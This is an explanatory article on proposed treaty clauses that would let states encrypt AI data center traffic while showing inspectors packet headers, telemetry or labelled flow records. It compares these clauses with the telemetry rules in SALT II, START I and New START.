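# Metadata transparency clauses for encrypted traffic in declared AI data centers

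## What is a metadata transparency clause, and what would it cover?

A metadata transparency clause is a possible term in an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). It would let a state encrypt the traffic of its AI data centers if the state showed foreign inspectors certain agreed facts about that traffic, such as which machines exchanged data, how much and when. No treaty in force has such a clause, and no published draft is known to contain one. The idea is based on research proposals for checking AI agreements, ordinary network engineering and nuclear arms treaties, which set rules for encrypted signals from missile tests.

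Suppose two rival states agree that their large AI data centers may serve existing models to users but may not train large new ones. Each state declares its data centers by reporting their location, chips and permitted uses. Inspectors from one state visit a declared data center in the other, count the chips and ask to see the traffic on the network cables. The host, meaning the state and the companies that operate the site, refuses because the traffic includes users' prompts and sometimes model weights, the billions of learned numbers that would let a rival run a copy of a model. But the inspectors can't tell from racks of identical chips whether the site is serving models or training them. A metadata transparency clause is a compromise between the host's need to protect this data and the inspectors' need to check how the chips are used. Technical papers usually call the host the "prover"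 and the inspector the "verifier".

The clause could take three forms. First, the host could encrypt only the content of each packet and leave the header, which holds the addressing information, in cleartext (readable form) for inspectors to record. Second, the host's equipment could report a fixed set of telemetry fields, which are measurements taken at regular intervals, such as the number of bytes a port sent in five minutes. Third, the host's network cards or switches could write a flow summary for each series of packets between the same two endpoints, listing its byte count and its start and end times, and cryptographically sign each summary so that later changes would be detectable.

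### Why inspectors would want to see traffic

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use nearly the same rule as one of their three test cases, which covers how to verify that known computing capacity is not running a large training job. They chose it partly because the size of a training run sometimes serves as a proxy for the risk of the resulting model. They assume that any cheater would be a state with ample resources.

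Counting chips is of limited use to inspectors against such an opponent. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, include data center inspections among ten ways to detect violations, but they think inspectors could probably catch an unauthorized training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity. They also warn that states may see on-site inspections as intruding on privacy and sovereignty.

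Training and serving load a network differently, so network traffic can help tell them apart. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to use this difference without reading the traffic. A site would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and a link to the outside with so little bandwidth that it could carry a model's text answers but not the data that distributed training requires. They expect this to need only minor modifications to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring, but no access to the host's code. A metadata clause would use the same difference but rely on traffic records instead of restricting bandwidth. The host's network would keep its full speed, but the check would depend on whether the records were true.

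None of these tools is close to deployment. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) argues that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that verification tools would let them turn back on. The author disclaims expertise, but Scher and Thiergart similarly say that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of research before they can be deployed.

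### Packets, headers and the networks inside a data center

Computers split data into packets before sending it. Each packet has a payload, which is the content (such as part of a prompt or of a model weights file), preceded by one or more headers. On a typical Ethernet network, the outermost header holds the hardware addresses of the devices at each end of a cable, the next holds the network addresses of the original sender and final recipient, and a third identifies the sending and receiving programs. Metadata includes the headers and also facts that no header contains, such as when a packet passed, the total volume of traffic over an hour, or a label that ties a transfer to a particular job.

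Engineers divide data center traffic by direction. North-south traffic passes between the data center and the outside world, and includes users' requests, the model's answers and administrators' logins. East-west traffic passes between machines inside the data center. In the research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (last updated in April 2026), Cankaya splits east-west traffic into two networks, or "fabrics". The storage fabric connects the computing machines to the file systems, so it carries training data, model weights as machines load them, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). The compute fabric connects the accelerators (the GPUs and similar chips that do the arithmetic) so that many of them can work as one processor.

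The volumes differ enormously. The figures below come from Cankaya's estimates for an example commercial unit of 32 servers with 256 NVIDIA GPUs.

| Network | What crosses it | Estimate for one 256-GPU unit |
|---|---|---|
| North-south | Requests, answers, administrative access | About 0.77 gigabits per second while serving a model |
| Storage fabric (east-west) | Training data, model weights, checkpoints | Capacity of 25,600 gigabits per second, with average use near 6% |
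| Compute fabric (east-west) | Gradients and intermediate results | Capacity of 204,800 gigabits per second on links to other units |

The north-south figure is small because text takes little data to send. Cankaya assumes that the unit produces 385,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one) and that each takes 250 bytes to send. Nearly all of those bytes are overhead. In the note's example, delivering the word "Hello" takes 228 characters. The compute links could carry more than 250,000 times as much data as the north-south traffic. Comparing a capacity with an average load exaggerates the contrast, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

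These networks are physically separate in some facilities and share switches in others. In NVIDIA's standard units, the compute fabric has its own switches, while storage and ordinary Ethernet traffic sometimes share them. This affects how much a clause must ask for. Where a cable belongs to only one network, inspectors can tell from its position what kind of traffic it carries, and Cankaya considers that stronger assurance than a packet's addresses. On a shared switch, inspectors would have to sort the traffic by its addresses and labels, both of which the host controls.

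Where traffic is measured also matters. All north-south traffic must cross the edge of the building, but east-west traffic can stay within a single server, rack, group of racks or data hall, and a record made at one level misses traffic that stays below it. Google's TPU pods, groups of the company's own accelerators, can contain more than 9,000 chips. Cankaya points out that an entire frontier training run could finish inside one pod without any traffic crossing the links between pods. A clause that covered only those links would produce no record of the run.

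### Why training makes machines exchange gradients

A model's behavior depends on its weights, *w*. In each training step, a machine runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error with a loss function *L*, and calculates the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The machine then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and starts on the next batch.

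One machine would take far too long over a large model, so developers use data parallelism: many copies of the model work at the same time on different batches. With *N* copies, copy *i* processes batch *Bᵢ* and obtains its own gradient, *gᵢ* = ∇*L*(*w*; *Bᵢ*). If each copy then followed its own gradient, the copies would drift apart into *N* different models. To prevent this, they first combine their results and all take the same step:

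*w* ← *w* − *η* · (*g₁* + *g₂* + … + *g_N*) / *N*

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Every copy obtains the sum through an exchange called an all-reduce, which happens at every step in standard data parallelism.

For example, a model with 100 billion weights has a gradient of 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number. In a common arrangement, *N* copies of the model pass partial sums around a ring, and each copy sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times that amount per step, or almost 400 gigabytes when *N* is large. At Cankaya's 250 bytes per token, the same volume would deliver about 1.6 billion tokens of answers to users.

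Training traffic is also regular, since all the copies must wait for the exchange before continuing. In RCR Wireless' *How AI workloads are changing the rules of testing in data centers* (2026), Stephen Douglas of Spirent describes training as heavy in east-west traffic (traffic between servers) and so tightly synchronized that even minor packet losses can disrupt it. Serving a model produces bursts, because requests arrive unpredictably and vary in size. Spirent sells network test equipment, so Douglas has a commercial interest, but his description matches what one would expect from the mathematics.

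Heavy internal traffic does not prove that training is taking place, though. Large models do not fit on one chip, so serving them also spreads work across machines. With pipeline parallelism, for example, each machine holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose published figures Cankaya uses, served its V3 and R1 models with groups of 4 servers that read the prompts and groups of 18 that wrote the answers, which requires sending large blocks of intermediate data from one group to the other. Training and serving differ in their traffic patterns. Results only flow forward through the layers when a pipeline is serving, whereas training also sends gradients back, and the copies of the model periodically stop to combine them.

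The treaty in the example forbids only *large* training runs, but small ones, such as adjusting an existing model for a customer, would also produce gradients. Inspectors would therefore need to know how many machines took part and for how long. They would also need to look beyond east-west traffic, since Scher and Thiergart warn that one large run might be split across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Some of the gradient exchange would then leave the building as north-south traffic.

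### What encryption hides and who holds the keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read them. How much it hides depends on the network layer at which the host applies it. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, encrypts the payload but leaves the network addresses readable. An encrypted tunnel between two sites encrypts whole packets, including their original headers, so an observer sees only the addresses of the tunnel's two ends. Even then, anyone with a device on the cable can measure how many bytes pass and when, unless the host pads the traffic with dummy data. A treaty that merely permitted "encryption" would let the host choose among these options.

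Cankaya notes that traffic crossing a data center's boundary is now often plaintext, because AI providers typically decrypt users' TLS connections at an edge site before the requests reach the facility. A host that expected foreign inspectors at that boundary would have an obvious reason to encrypt the traffic.

A host that holds the encryption keys could offer a check of the encrypted traffic's contents in place of metadata. With ordinary encryption, the server's operator holds the session keys, the temporary keys that protect one connection, and can store them for use after the connection has ended. Cankaya's proposal relies on this. The host would keep the traffic and the keys, and later feed both into a secured verification cluster, where computers would check the contents against the host's declarations without passing them on to the inspector. The host would have to accept that its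 secrets will enter a machine over which a rival has some influence. A metadata clause is for hosts that will not accept this.

A trusted execution environment changes what is possible. This is a form of hardware isolation that keeps data and keys hidden even from the operator of the machine, so that a cloud customer, for instance, need not trust the cloud company. If the keys are short-lived and exist only inside the protected hardware, then neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover them afterwards. A host could be entirely willing to decrypt and still be unable to. Cankaya discusses ways around the problem, and all have a price:

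- The host could leave the monitored links unencrypted, which gives up the isolation.
- The checking program could run inside the protected hardware, but then both states must trust the company that made the chip.
- A device in the middle of the link could decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, at the cost of more complexity and some overhead.

If the parties reject all of these, metadata is most of what remains for inspectors to examine.

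How often this would come up depends on the hardware. In Cankaya's April 2026 account, NVIDIA was the only company in the industry moving toward encryption between accelerators. It planned a single trusted environment spanning its processors, its GPUs and NVLink, which connects GPUs over short distances. To Cankaya's knowledge, the encryption applied at least to NVLink and to storage traffic passing through NVIDIA's BlueField network cards. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, AMD's Instinct, and the chips of Cerebras and Groq did not encrypt their interconnects. Cankaya concluded that most frontier AI computing ran on unencrypted internal networks.

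The note describes the technology as not yet mature for production training, even on NVIDIA hardware. The Hopper generation encrypts data in software and passes it through a memory buffer on the way to or from the GPU, which measurably slows transfers. The Blackwell generation can encrypt this connection in hardware, but only if both the GPU and the central processor support the feature. It also needs a version of the connection that, among Blackwell chips, only the later Blackwell Ultra officially supports. Cankaya expected full deployment of fast encrypted transfers between machines no earlier than the Rubin generation. This is one researcher's reading at one date, and a new generation of chips can overturn it. It suggests that in spring 2026 a host could still have left most internal traffic readable without changing anything, and that doing so will become less natural as NVIDIA's plans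 advance.

### Where the clause fits among other checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most systematic map of the alternatives, in a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and had not yet gone through formal peer review. They consider rules on uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, and they divide the inspector's task in two. Inspectors must check that the declared uses of the chips comply with the rules, and they must check that there are no undeclared uses, whether at known sites or at hidden ones. For this they propose six largely independent layers of verification:

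1. security features built into the AI chips
2. network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a link for monitoring
3. analog sensors, such as power meters
4. whistleblower programs
5. interviews with personnel
6. national intelligence activities

A metadata transparency clause most closely resembles the network taps. It would be useful mainly at known sites, where it could help show that the host has accounted for all the work its chips did. It would not help find a secret data center. It would also provide less evidence than the taps that Baker and colleagues describe, which intercept the data passing between chips so that a confidential analysis can compare them with the host's declarations. Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to verify, from the data a cluster's accelerators exchanged, that the cluster ran only the workload the host claimed. If researchers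 cannot yet do this with the contents of the traffic, inspectors should not expect to do it with byte counts and timestamps alone. Determining only whether a site is running a large training job may well be easier.

Which layer the clause belongs to also depends on which of the three designs is chosen. With cleartext headers, inspectors could record the data using their own tap. Telemetry fields and flow summaries come from equipment that the host owns and operates, so the inspecting state may not trust whoever supplied the hardware, a weakness that Baker and colleagues also find in security features built into chips. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. A metadata clause is at best a partial version of one layer and would need support from others, such as power readings that inspectors could compare with the reported traffic.

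Governments are not yet negotiating at this level of detail. As of early December 2026, the United States and China have an official dialogue on AI, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The US Treasury Secretary said Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

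## How did nuclear arms treaties handle encrypted missile telemetry?

Between 1979 and 2010, Washington and Moscow signed three treaties with rules on encrypted signals from missile tests. These rules are the closest known precedent for a metadata transparency clause. In each treaty, the negotiators set a different limit on how much of a signal a state could hide when its rival used that signal to check compliance.

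### What a rival could learn from a missile test

During a test flight, a missile transmits measurements to the ground, such as its acceleration and the timing of its stages. Engineers depend on these measurements, called telemetry, because they often can't recover the missile. Foreign ships, aircraft and ground stations within range can also record the transmission.

The broadcast was useful for arms control because the treaties limited properties that satellite photographs do not show. SALT II, the 1979 treaty from the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, limited a missile's throw-weight. The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists defines throw-weight as the combined weight of the reentry vehicles (the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere), the dispenser that aims and releases them, and any decoys or other aids for getting past defenses.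 Each side could test and deploy only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if, among other things, its throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent from that of the types tested by May 1, 1979.

Analysts can estimate a missile's throw-weight from its acceleration. Leaving gravity aside, an engine with thrust *F* gives a missile of mass *m* an acceleration of *a* = *F*/*m*, so analysts who know the thrust and acceleration can calculate the mass. Suppose a missile's last stage has a thrust of 200,000 newtons and accelerates at 40 meters per second squared just before its fuel runs out. The total mass is then 200,000 / 40 = 5,000 kilograms. If the empty stage weighs 1,000 kilograms, the throw-weight is 4,000 kilograms. An error of 0.1 meters per second squared in the acceleration would change the result by about 12.5 kilograms, far less than the 200 kilograms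 that would make this missile a new type. In practice, analysts would also be unsure of the thrust and the weight of the empty stage.

Telemetry can also help analysts count warheads, because a dispenser maneuvers before it releases each reentry vehicle. SALT II capped the number of these maneuvers in a test, whether or not the missile released anything. The cap for the Soviet RS-20, for instance, was ten, the largest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in tests. Without this rule, a state could have rehearsed the release of twelve warheads with a missile that carried ten.

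A state might encrypt its telemetry to keep foreign engineers from learning about its designs, including features that no treaty limits, or to hide a violation. A rival that can't read the signal can't tell which reason applies.

### SALT II allowed encryption unless it impeded verification

SALT II had no on-site inspections. Each side relied on its "national technical means", meaning its own satellites, radars and listening stations. In Article XV, both sides promised not to interfere with these means and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. An agreed interpretation of the article applied the concealment rule to telemetry. Each side could encrypt its telemetry, but neither could engage in "deliberate denial of telemetric information", by encryption or other means, "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

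Lawyers might call this a purpose test, since the legality of encryption depended on its aim and effect. This approach let a state protect any measurement irrelevant to the treaty. It also saved negotiators from having to agree on a list of measurements that the next generation of missiles might have made obsolete.

The two sides had to agree on what "impedes" meant in each case, and the treaty gave them little help. It defined deliberate concealment measures as measures carried out deliberately to hinder or impede verification, which is circular. Suppose Soviet engineers had encrypted half the channels in a test and claimed the other half was enough to check compliance. To rebut this, American officials would have had to name the measurements they lacked and explain why their radars and satellites could not supply them. That would have told Moscow what American intelligence could and could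 not see. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, could discuss ambiguous situations, but each side supplied information to it voluntarily, and neither had to accept the other's view.

SALT II never entered into force. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that in January 1980 President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, President Reagan withdrew from the agreement in 1986, citing several Soviet violations, including the encryption of telemetry and the deployment of the SS-25 as a second new type of missile. These two charges were related because whether the SS-25 counted as new depended partly on its throw-weight, which encryption could make harder to measure. Reagan's accusation does not establish that the Soviet Union broke the rule. The two governments had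 no agreed measure of what verification required, so either could interpret "impedes" in its own favor.

### START I banned encryption and made testers explain their data

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, was the two governments' next attempt, signed in July 1991. Article X, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, obliged a tester to take measurements on board during every flight test of a long-range ballistic missile and to broadcast all of them. It also prohibited "any activity that denies full access to telemetric information", and gave four examples:

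- encrypting the signal
- jamming it
- sending it in a narrow beam that others could not pick up
- "encapsulation", or recording measurements on board instead of broadcasting them

Under this ban, encryption was a violation unless an exemption applied, so a complaining state no longer had to prove that the missing data mattered.

A tester could have evaded a ban on encryption alone by switching off its transmitter. Requiring testers to measure and broadcast data only partly solved this, because they still chose what to measure. The negotiators therefore also required the tester to provide, after each test, an acceleration profile covering all the missile's stages and its dispenser. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information* specifies at least five values per second, each with a precision better than 0.1 meters per second squared where possible. According to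 the US government commentary reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, a tester that had made no relevant measurements would still have to provide a profile based on engineering estimates. In the commentary, the US government expected the profiles to help analysts assess throw-weight and count both real and simulated releases of reentry vehicles.

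The tester also had to hand over recordings of everything it had broadcast. The deadline was 50 days after the test, which the parties later extended to 65. Even with a perfect recording, someone who doesn't know the format can't tell where one measurement ends and the next begins, or whether a number is a temperature or an acceleration. The protocol therefore required "interpretive data", the information needed to read the recordings, and limited how much of it each side received.

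For all telemetry except that broadcast from a reentry vehicle, the tester had to describe the format completely, including the number of bits in each word, the position of every data element, the representation of negative values and any compression. The other side could then turn the bits into numbers. The tester had to name a measurement and explain how to convert it into physical units only if the other side needed it to work out the acceleration of the stages and dispenser, when they separated, or when the missile released its reentry vehicles. The treaty's limits depended on these accelerations and times. The other side received many other numbers without being told what they measured, though it could try to guess.

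Each side had to demonstrate its telemetry tapes and playback machines and let the other side acquire the machines. A side that received incomplete or unreadable tapes had 45 days to complain, according to the US commentary, and the tester then had 30 days to explain the problem or, if possible, provide new copies.

Article X also contained exemptions. Each side could encapsulate or encrypt measurements in up to eleven flight tests a year, with no more than four of them for any one type of missile that had been tested with a dispenser. A flight that used both methods counted twice. The annual quota sounds generous, but the protocol tightly restricted what a tester could hide on those flights:

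- **Encapsulation** applied only to measurements in a reentry vehicle during the part of its descent when hot, electrically charged gas blocks radio signals. The American Minuteman II could record its reentry vehicle's data throughout the flight, because changing the old design would have been difficult and expensive.
- **Encryption** applied only to former and retired types of missile, plus up to two flights a year of one existing type, which a state could not change until it had retired that type. It could cover only data about the missile's front section, and only after the front section had separated from the rest.

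A tester could never encrypt data about the stages or the dispenser, so the other side got the information it needed on throw-weight and releases even from an exempt flight. Article X also barred testers from broadcasting such data from a reentry vehicle. The commentary on the protocol does not explain this rule, but without it a tester could have moved the data to a channel for which it did not have to provide interpretive data.

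### New START left most tests outside the ban

START I expired in December 2009. During the talks on its successor, New START, Russia argued that it should no longer have to share telemetry, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that this was delaying the agreement. New START entered into force in February 2011 with a much weaker telemetry rule.

The telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, let each state decide before a launch whether it might offer the data for exchange. The state could not encrypt data it might offer, but on every other launch it could use "any method of denying access". A state could therefore encrypt most of its tests and keep a sensitive new design out of the exchange.

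The exchanges covered few launches. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet critical of the arrangement, put the maximum at five a year. But the parties agreed to exchange data on only one launch each for every year from 2011 to 2018, according to the *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs*, a series of annual decisions by the treaty's joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The series ends with the decision of April 2019. The Daily Signal argued that exchanging so little reduced whatever transparency the data might have provided.

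The parties also narrowed the contents of the recordings. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) set out how to demonstrate recordings and playback equipment. *Agreement Number 2*, signed the same day, specified which part of the flight the recordings had to cover. The table compares this exchange with the one under START I.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | Every flight test | One launch per side for each year from 2011 to 2018 |
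| Part of the flight | All telemetry broadcast during the test | From first-stage ignition to the command that separates the dispenser, or the first other object for delivery, from the final stage |
| Format and encoding | Yes, except for broadcasts from reentry vehicles | Yes |
| Meaning of the measurements | Names and conversion factors for acceleration, separations and releases | What is needed to identify the separation command |
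| Acceleration profile | Yes | No |
| Data from reentry vehicles | Recordings, but no interpretive data | None |

Because of the cut-off point, recordings from a missile with a dispenser stopped before it had released any warheads. That would have been a serious defect in START I, but New START set no limit on throw-weight, and inspectors could examine the reentry vehicles on deployed missiles. The Obama administration told the Senate that the telemetry exchange was for "increased transparency", in a passage published by the Federation of American Scientists. Critics could reasonably say that it provided little transparency, but it is harder to fault it as a check on the treaty's limits, which hardly depended on it. The governments may also have felt that they needed less proof. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* suggested that the end of the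 Cold War might have made each more confident that the other intended to comply.

The United States and Russia extended New START for five years in February 2021 (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### How well does the precedent fit a data center?

START I is a useful model in one respect: within a single technical signal, its negotiators exposed the measurements that bore on the treaty's limits and protected some of those that described the warhead's carrier. A metadata transparency clause would similarly expose facts about traffic while protecting its contents. But the treaty's rules worked partly because of the nature of missile tests, which differ from data centers in important ways.

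A rival could record a missile's telemetry for itself because the missile broadcast it by radio. When the tester later handed over its own tapes, the rival's analysts could compare the two recordings. The negotiators extended this check to data recorded on board the missile. When possible, the tester had to broadcast the reentry vehicle's measurements from before and after the radio blackout, and then some of those made during it. The US commentary explains that these broadcasts would help the monitoring side confirm that the tapes were authentic.

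East-west traffic runs through cables inside a building that the host controls, so inspectors will see only the host's records of it unless the host lets them attach their own device. A clause for data centers would therefore have to create new access, and a host may well resist that more strongly than a ban on encrypting telemetry, which preserved access the other side already had.

Missile tests were also rare and hard to hide. Each had a start and an end, and states could count them, so a quota of eleven exempt flights had a clear meaning. A data center runs continuously, and nothing in its traffic naturally corresponds to a single test. The volume of traffic, up to 25.6 terabytes a second on the compute links in Cankaya's example unit, would also rule out handing over complete recordings.

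The treaties' deadlines would also work poorly for AI data centers. Under START I, recordings could arrive 65 days after a test. Under New START, the parties waited until the following year to decide how many launches to cover, then had 60 days to deliver the data, so recordings of a launch in January 2012 could have arrived as late as April 2013. These delays were tolerable because missiles take years to design and deploy, but a training run of a few months could end before inspectors received any data.

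A deeper difference is that a flight test revealed physical properties that other missiles of the same type largely shared, so analysts could learn about a whole arsenal from a few tests. SALT II's limits depended on this, since they applied to types of missile. The use of a data center can change in an afternoon. The same chips may serve one model on Monday and train another on Tuesday, and inspectors could learn almost nothing about Tuesday from Monday's records. Exemptions would therefore be more dangerous for data centers. START I could allow exempt flights because they still exposed the stages and the dispenser, but a host that could withhold all its metadata for eleven days a year could use those days for the work that an AI treaty forbade.

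Finally, the secrets in telemetry belonged mostly to the governments that signed the treaties, so each could weigh what it would lose against what it would learn. The U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, an annex to START I's protocol, also barred the recipient from making the data public without agreement. Data center traffic, by contrast, concerns private companies and their customers, some of them in other countries. A publication ban would do little to reassure a company whose main competitors are in the inspecting state, because that state's government could privately pass what it learned to them.

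## What would inspectors get from packet headers left in cleartext?

START I required missile testers to broadcast their measurements in a form that others could record and read. A clause requiring cleartext headers would similarly let inspectors at a data center record each packet's headers with a network tap while the payload stayed encrypted.

### One packet, layer by layer

Suppose server A has finished part of a training step and must send 50 megabytes of gradients to server B. Passing the data through both operating systems would be slow, so AI clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which A's network card writes directly into B's memory. RoCEv2, a protocol that carries RDMA over Ethernet, limits each packet to 4,096 bytes of payload, so A's card splits the transfer into about 12,200 packets. These take about a millisecond to cross a link of 400 gigabits per second.

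Each packet starts with four headers: Ethernet, IP (Internet Protocol), UDP (User Datagram Protocol) and RDMA. Together they usually total 54 bytes. The first packet of a write has another 16 bytes that specify where in B's memory the data should go and the total size of the transfer.

| Header | Field | What an inspector learns | Does the network need it readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet | Hardware addresses | Which devices handle this stage of the journey | Yes, to forward the packet |
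| IP | Source and destination addresses | Which machine sent the packet and which should receive it | Yes, to choose a route |
| IP | Length | The packet's size, which a tap can also measure directly | Yes |
| IP | Priority and congestion marks | The traffic's priority, and whether a switch on the way was overloaded | Yes, switches read the priority and set the congestion mark |
| UDP | Source port | Little alone, but it helps separate parallel streams | Usually, to spread traffic over several routes |
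| UDP | Destination port | That this is RoCEv2 traffic, which uses port 4791 | Not for delivery, though switches may use it to sort traffic |
| RDMA | Operation code | Whether this is a write, a read or an acknowledgment, and whether it starts or ends a transfer | No |
| RDMA | Destination queue pair | Which of the receiving card's connections the packet belongs to | No |
| RDMA | Sequence number | The packet's place in the stream | No |
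| RDMA, first packet of a write | Memory address, remote key and transfer length | Where the data will go and how much is coming | No |

Switches need most of the Ethernet, IP and UDP fields, so a host would often leave them readable even without a treaty. Only the network cards at the two ends need the RDMA header. The clause would therefore mainly keep the RDMA header readable and rule out tunnels that hide the original addresses.

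Existing encryption protocols differ in how much of a packet they leave readable. MACsec, which protects a single cable, normally encrypts everything after the Ethernet addresses and its own tag. IPsec can leave the IP header readable between two machines, but it encrypts the UDP and RDMA headers. Google's PSP lets the sender choose where in the packet encryption begins, which is closer to what this clause would require.

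Inspectors could use addresses and packet sizes alone to calculate how much A sent to B in any millisecond. With the RDMA header, they could also see where each transfer starts and ends. In the example, the first packet's header gives the length of the write, 50 million bytes, and the sequence numbers count up through the remaining packets. A jump in the sequence numbers would mean that the inspectors' tap had missed some packets or that the packets had taken another cable. If the host also supplied a list matching addresses to declared machines, inspectors could count the machines that took part in a repeated exchange. If hundreds of machines each send equal blocks to a fixed neighbor, pause together and start again, they are probably combining gradients.

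The host has good reason to keep one of these fields, the remote key, secret. It works rather like a password, because a machine that can send packets on the right connection may use it to write to that part of B's memory. RoCEv2 places the key between the memory address and the transfer length, so a protocol that encrypts everything after a chosen point can't hide the key without also hiding the length. Inspectors would then have to calculate the length by adding up the packet sizes, which works if their tap records every packet.

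The clause would also miss any traffic that doesn't use Ethernet. Some clusters use InfiniBand, which has a similar RDMA header but different headers around it, so the clause would have to list InfiniBand's fields separately. The NVLink connections inside a server or rack have no Ethernet or IP headers at all. Cankaya expects one of NVIDIA's planned racks, the NVL576, to be powerful enough to train what counted as a frontier model in spring 2026. Readable Ethernet headers would reveal almost nothing about a training run that stayed inside such a rack.

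### How a header can be readable but protected from changes

A host that worries about tampering can still leave packet headers readable, because the sender can authenticate a header without encrypting it. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, an engineering firm's account of its experiments with recording traffic for AI verification, describes the usual method. AES-GCM, a common encryption algorithm, accepts "additional authenticated data", typically packet headers, which it leaves in cleartext but includes in its check for changes.

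With a secret key *K*, a header *H* and an encrypted payload *C*, the sender calculates a short tag:

*T* = MAC(*K*; *H*, *C*)

MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can feasibly predict without the key. The sender transmits *H*, *C* and *T*. The receiver, which also has the key, recalculates the tag from the header and payload that arrived. If someone changed even one digit of the queue pair number in transit, the two tags will almost certainly differ and the receiver will discard the packet.

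RoCEv2 packets already carry a checksum, but it is only designed to detect accidental errors. It uses no secret key, so anyone who alters a packet can calculate a new checksum to match. Amodo Design showed a related weakness in CRC32, a common checksum. The firm wrote two messages, one transferring 1,000 to Alice and the other 9,000, and adjusted a few characters of padding until both had the same checksum.

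An end-to-end authentication tag can't cover header fields that change in transit. Switches change the Ethernet addresses at each routing step, reduce the hop counter in the IP header and sometimes set the congestion mark, so the sender has to leave those fields out when computing the tag.

Inspectors also need the AES-GCM key to check the tag, though not to read the header, and with that key they could decrypt the payload too. The host could calculate a second tag with a separate key and share only that key. But then both sides could produce valid tags, so if they later disagreed about a record, the tag would not show who wrote it.

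For this reason, inspectors may prefer to protect their own recordings. In Amodo Design's setting, the inspector controls the device behind the tap, which can tag the traffic with a key that no one else has. The host then can't forge or alter a stored record without being detected. This protects the record only from the tap onward, so a host could still write false values into a header before sending it.

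### Labels that describe each transfer

Engineers designed network headers to deliver data, so no field records what the data are for. A 50-megabyte write might contain gradients or part of a key-value (KV) cache, which holds the intermediate results that a model keeps for text it has already processed. DeepSeek's two groups of servers exchange these caches.

Cankaya proposes that the host label each transfer with the job ID, the type of tensor (an array of numbers, such as a gradient or a KV cache), the layer index, the token position and the training step.

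To see what this adds, suppose the model with 100 billion weights from the earlier example has 80 equal layers, and 50 copies of it, each spread over 8 servers, are training together. At two bytes per number, the gradient for one layer is 2.5 gigabytes, which a ring all-reduce splits into 50 pieces of 50 megabytes. Later, the same servers run inference for a different model, whose KV cache takes 4,096 bytes per token in each layer. For a prompt of 12,200 tokens, one layer's cache is also about 50 megabytes.

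| | Transfer on Monday | Transfer on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| **From the headers** | | |
| Sender and receiver | 10.0.3.17 to 10.0.3.18 | 10.0.3.17 to 10.0.3.18 |
| Operation | RDMA write | RDMA write |
| Size | About 50 megabytes | About 50 megabytes |
| **From the labels** | | |
| Job ID | 7731 | 2208 |
| Tensor type | Gradient | KV cache |
| Layer index | 41 | 41 |
| Token position | None | 1 to 12,200 |
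| Training step | 18,250 | None |

An inspector with only the headers could not reliably tell these two transfers apart, although the pattern over several minutes would help. With the labels, the inspector could immediately identify Monday's transfer as training and connect it to a particular job, which could be compared with the host's declarations. If the host had declared job 7731 as a small, 500-step adjustment to an existing model on 8 servers, a label from step 18,250 would contradict this, and so would gradients for the same job from 400 servers.

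Inspectors could also compare the labels with the sizes and counts in the headers. In a ring of 50 copies, each copy sends 2 × (50 − 1) = 98 pieces per layer in every step. If the labels describe 50 copies but inspectors find only 40 pieces, either the tap has missed some traffic or the labels are wrong. Inspectors could likewise check that a KV cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

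Cankaya designed the labels for a more intrusive system, in which the tap captures a random sample of the tensors themselves. A secure cluster would then use the label to find the matching part of the declared work, repeat it, and check whether it produced the same numbers. Without a label, the inspectors would have to search for the captured tensor among the enormous number of intermediate results from the repeated computation. The label would also identify each tensor and mark where it began and ended, so the tap wouldn't need to infer this from the traffic.

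Under a metadata clause, the payload stays encrypted, so inspectors could not make this comparison unless the host later supplied the keys. Without the keys, a label would be a claim by the host that inspectors could test only against other metadata. Labels are therefore less valuable here than in Cankaya's system, but they are still useful because they commit the host to a detailed account that it must keep consistent across thousands of machines.

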